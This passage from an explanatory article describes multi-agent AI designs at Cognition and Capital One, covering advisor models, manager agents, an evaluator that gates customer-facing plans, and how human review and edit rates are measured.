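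In another design, a fast, cheap model can query a stronger one for advice. Cognition found that its own model SWE-1.5 was too weak for this role because it couldn't identify when to send a query or what to include in it. Pairs of strong models from different companies did better, each helping with the tasks it did best. The design can't save much money if the cheap model has to be almost as capable as the stronger one, and designers can't rely on the cheap model to request a review when it needs one.

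For projects lasting a week or more, a manager agent divides the work among several copies of Devin and combines the results. The copies run in parallel on separate virtual machines, so the single-writer rule seems to apply to each piece rather than to the whole project. Conflicts can still arise between the pieces. Cognition says the problem of how one worker should pass on a discovery that affects the others is unsolved, which is close to Yan's original objection. The company still rejects loose networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction".

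People still review agents' work, and their time is limited. Cognition's customers had begun running several agents on their own, then struggled to manage and review them all. Latent Space reports that Devin's share of code changes at Cognition itself rose from 16% to 80%. If people review each change as carefully as before, more output creates a queue like the one at Cursor's integrator. An automatic reviewer can shorten the queue by removing obvious faults, but people must then decide how far to trust its approval.

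### Approval before an action reaches a customer

The bank Capital One reviews its agents' plans before carrying them out, because a business can't let an agent try many actions on a customer and keep the one that works. Its Chat Concierge helps people compare cars and book test drives through dealers' websites. According to VentureBeat, one agent talks to the customer, another makes a plan, a third evaluates their work, and a fourth explains the plan and confirms it with the customer.

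The evaluator simulates carrying out the plan and compares the outcome with the bank's rules. If it finds a problem, it rejects the plan and tells the planner where the problem seems to be. The two repeat this until the plan is acceptable. As described, this is a blocking gate, unlike ChatDev's review, which lets work through after a set number of rounds. VentureBeat reports that the bank modelled the evaluator on its own independent risk and audit staff.

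Capital One's *Driving the future of car buying with agentic AI* uses a test drive as an example. The system confirms which car the buyer wants to try, makes a plan, has an evaluator check it for errors, simulates it and explains it to the buyer. The evaluator and the buyer can catch different mistakes. The buyer can easily notice the wrong car or an inconvenient time but probably doesn't know the bank's rules. The evaluator can check the plan against those rules, but if the conversation was ambiguous, it can't detect that the buyer meant a different car.

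Approving a plan is usually quicker than inspecting finished work, but it protects the customer only if the action matches the approved plan. If a customer approved a Saturday test drive and the booking agent then chose Sunday because Saturday was full, the booking tool would have to request approval again.

Capital One also limits the damage a mistake can do. Prem Natarajan, its head of enterprise AI, told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to start with low-risk uses that were still complex enough to learn from. A mistaken test-drive booking is annoying but easy to cancel. Success with bookings doesn't show that the same evaluator would be reliable enough to approve loans.

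After the launch, the company cut the system's response time to a fifth of what it had been, which Natarajan attributes partly to building its own multi-agent software. Speed matters for this kind of gate because the customer may have to wait while the system evaluates a plan, rejects it and makes another.

The published results give little evidence of how well the evaluator reviews plans. Fortune reports that the system was 55% more successful at turning enquiries into buyers, while VentureBeat reports that customer engagement improved by up to 55% in some cases. These are different claims, and neither shows how many bad plans the evaluator stopped, how many it missed or how many good plans it rejected.

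Capital One's system can hand a conversation to human staff when needed, according to TWIML AI's *How Capital One Delivers Multi-Agent Systems with Rashmi Shetty* (2026). The bank also uses a similar team of agents to help its customer service staff. These agents summarise a customer's situation for an employee, who can correct the summary (Doerrfeld, *Inside Capital One's multi-agent system*, 2026). The common platform includes security and policy controls, so individual teams don't have to build their own. Teams are therefore less likely to forget a check, provided that their agents cannot act outside the platform.

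Capital One counts how often employees edit the summaries and reports that this rate has fallen by about 80%. The summaries may have become much more accurate, but employees may also have grown used to accepting them and begun to read them less carefully. The bank could distinguish these explanations by inserting known errors into practice summaries and measuring how many employees correct.
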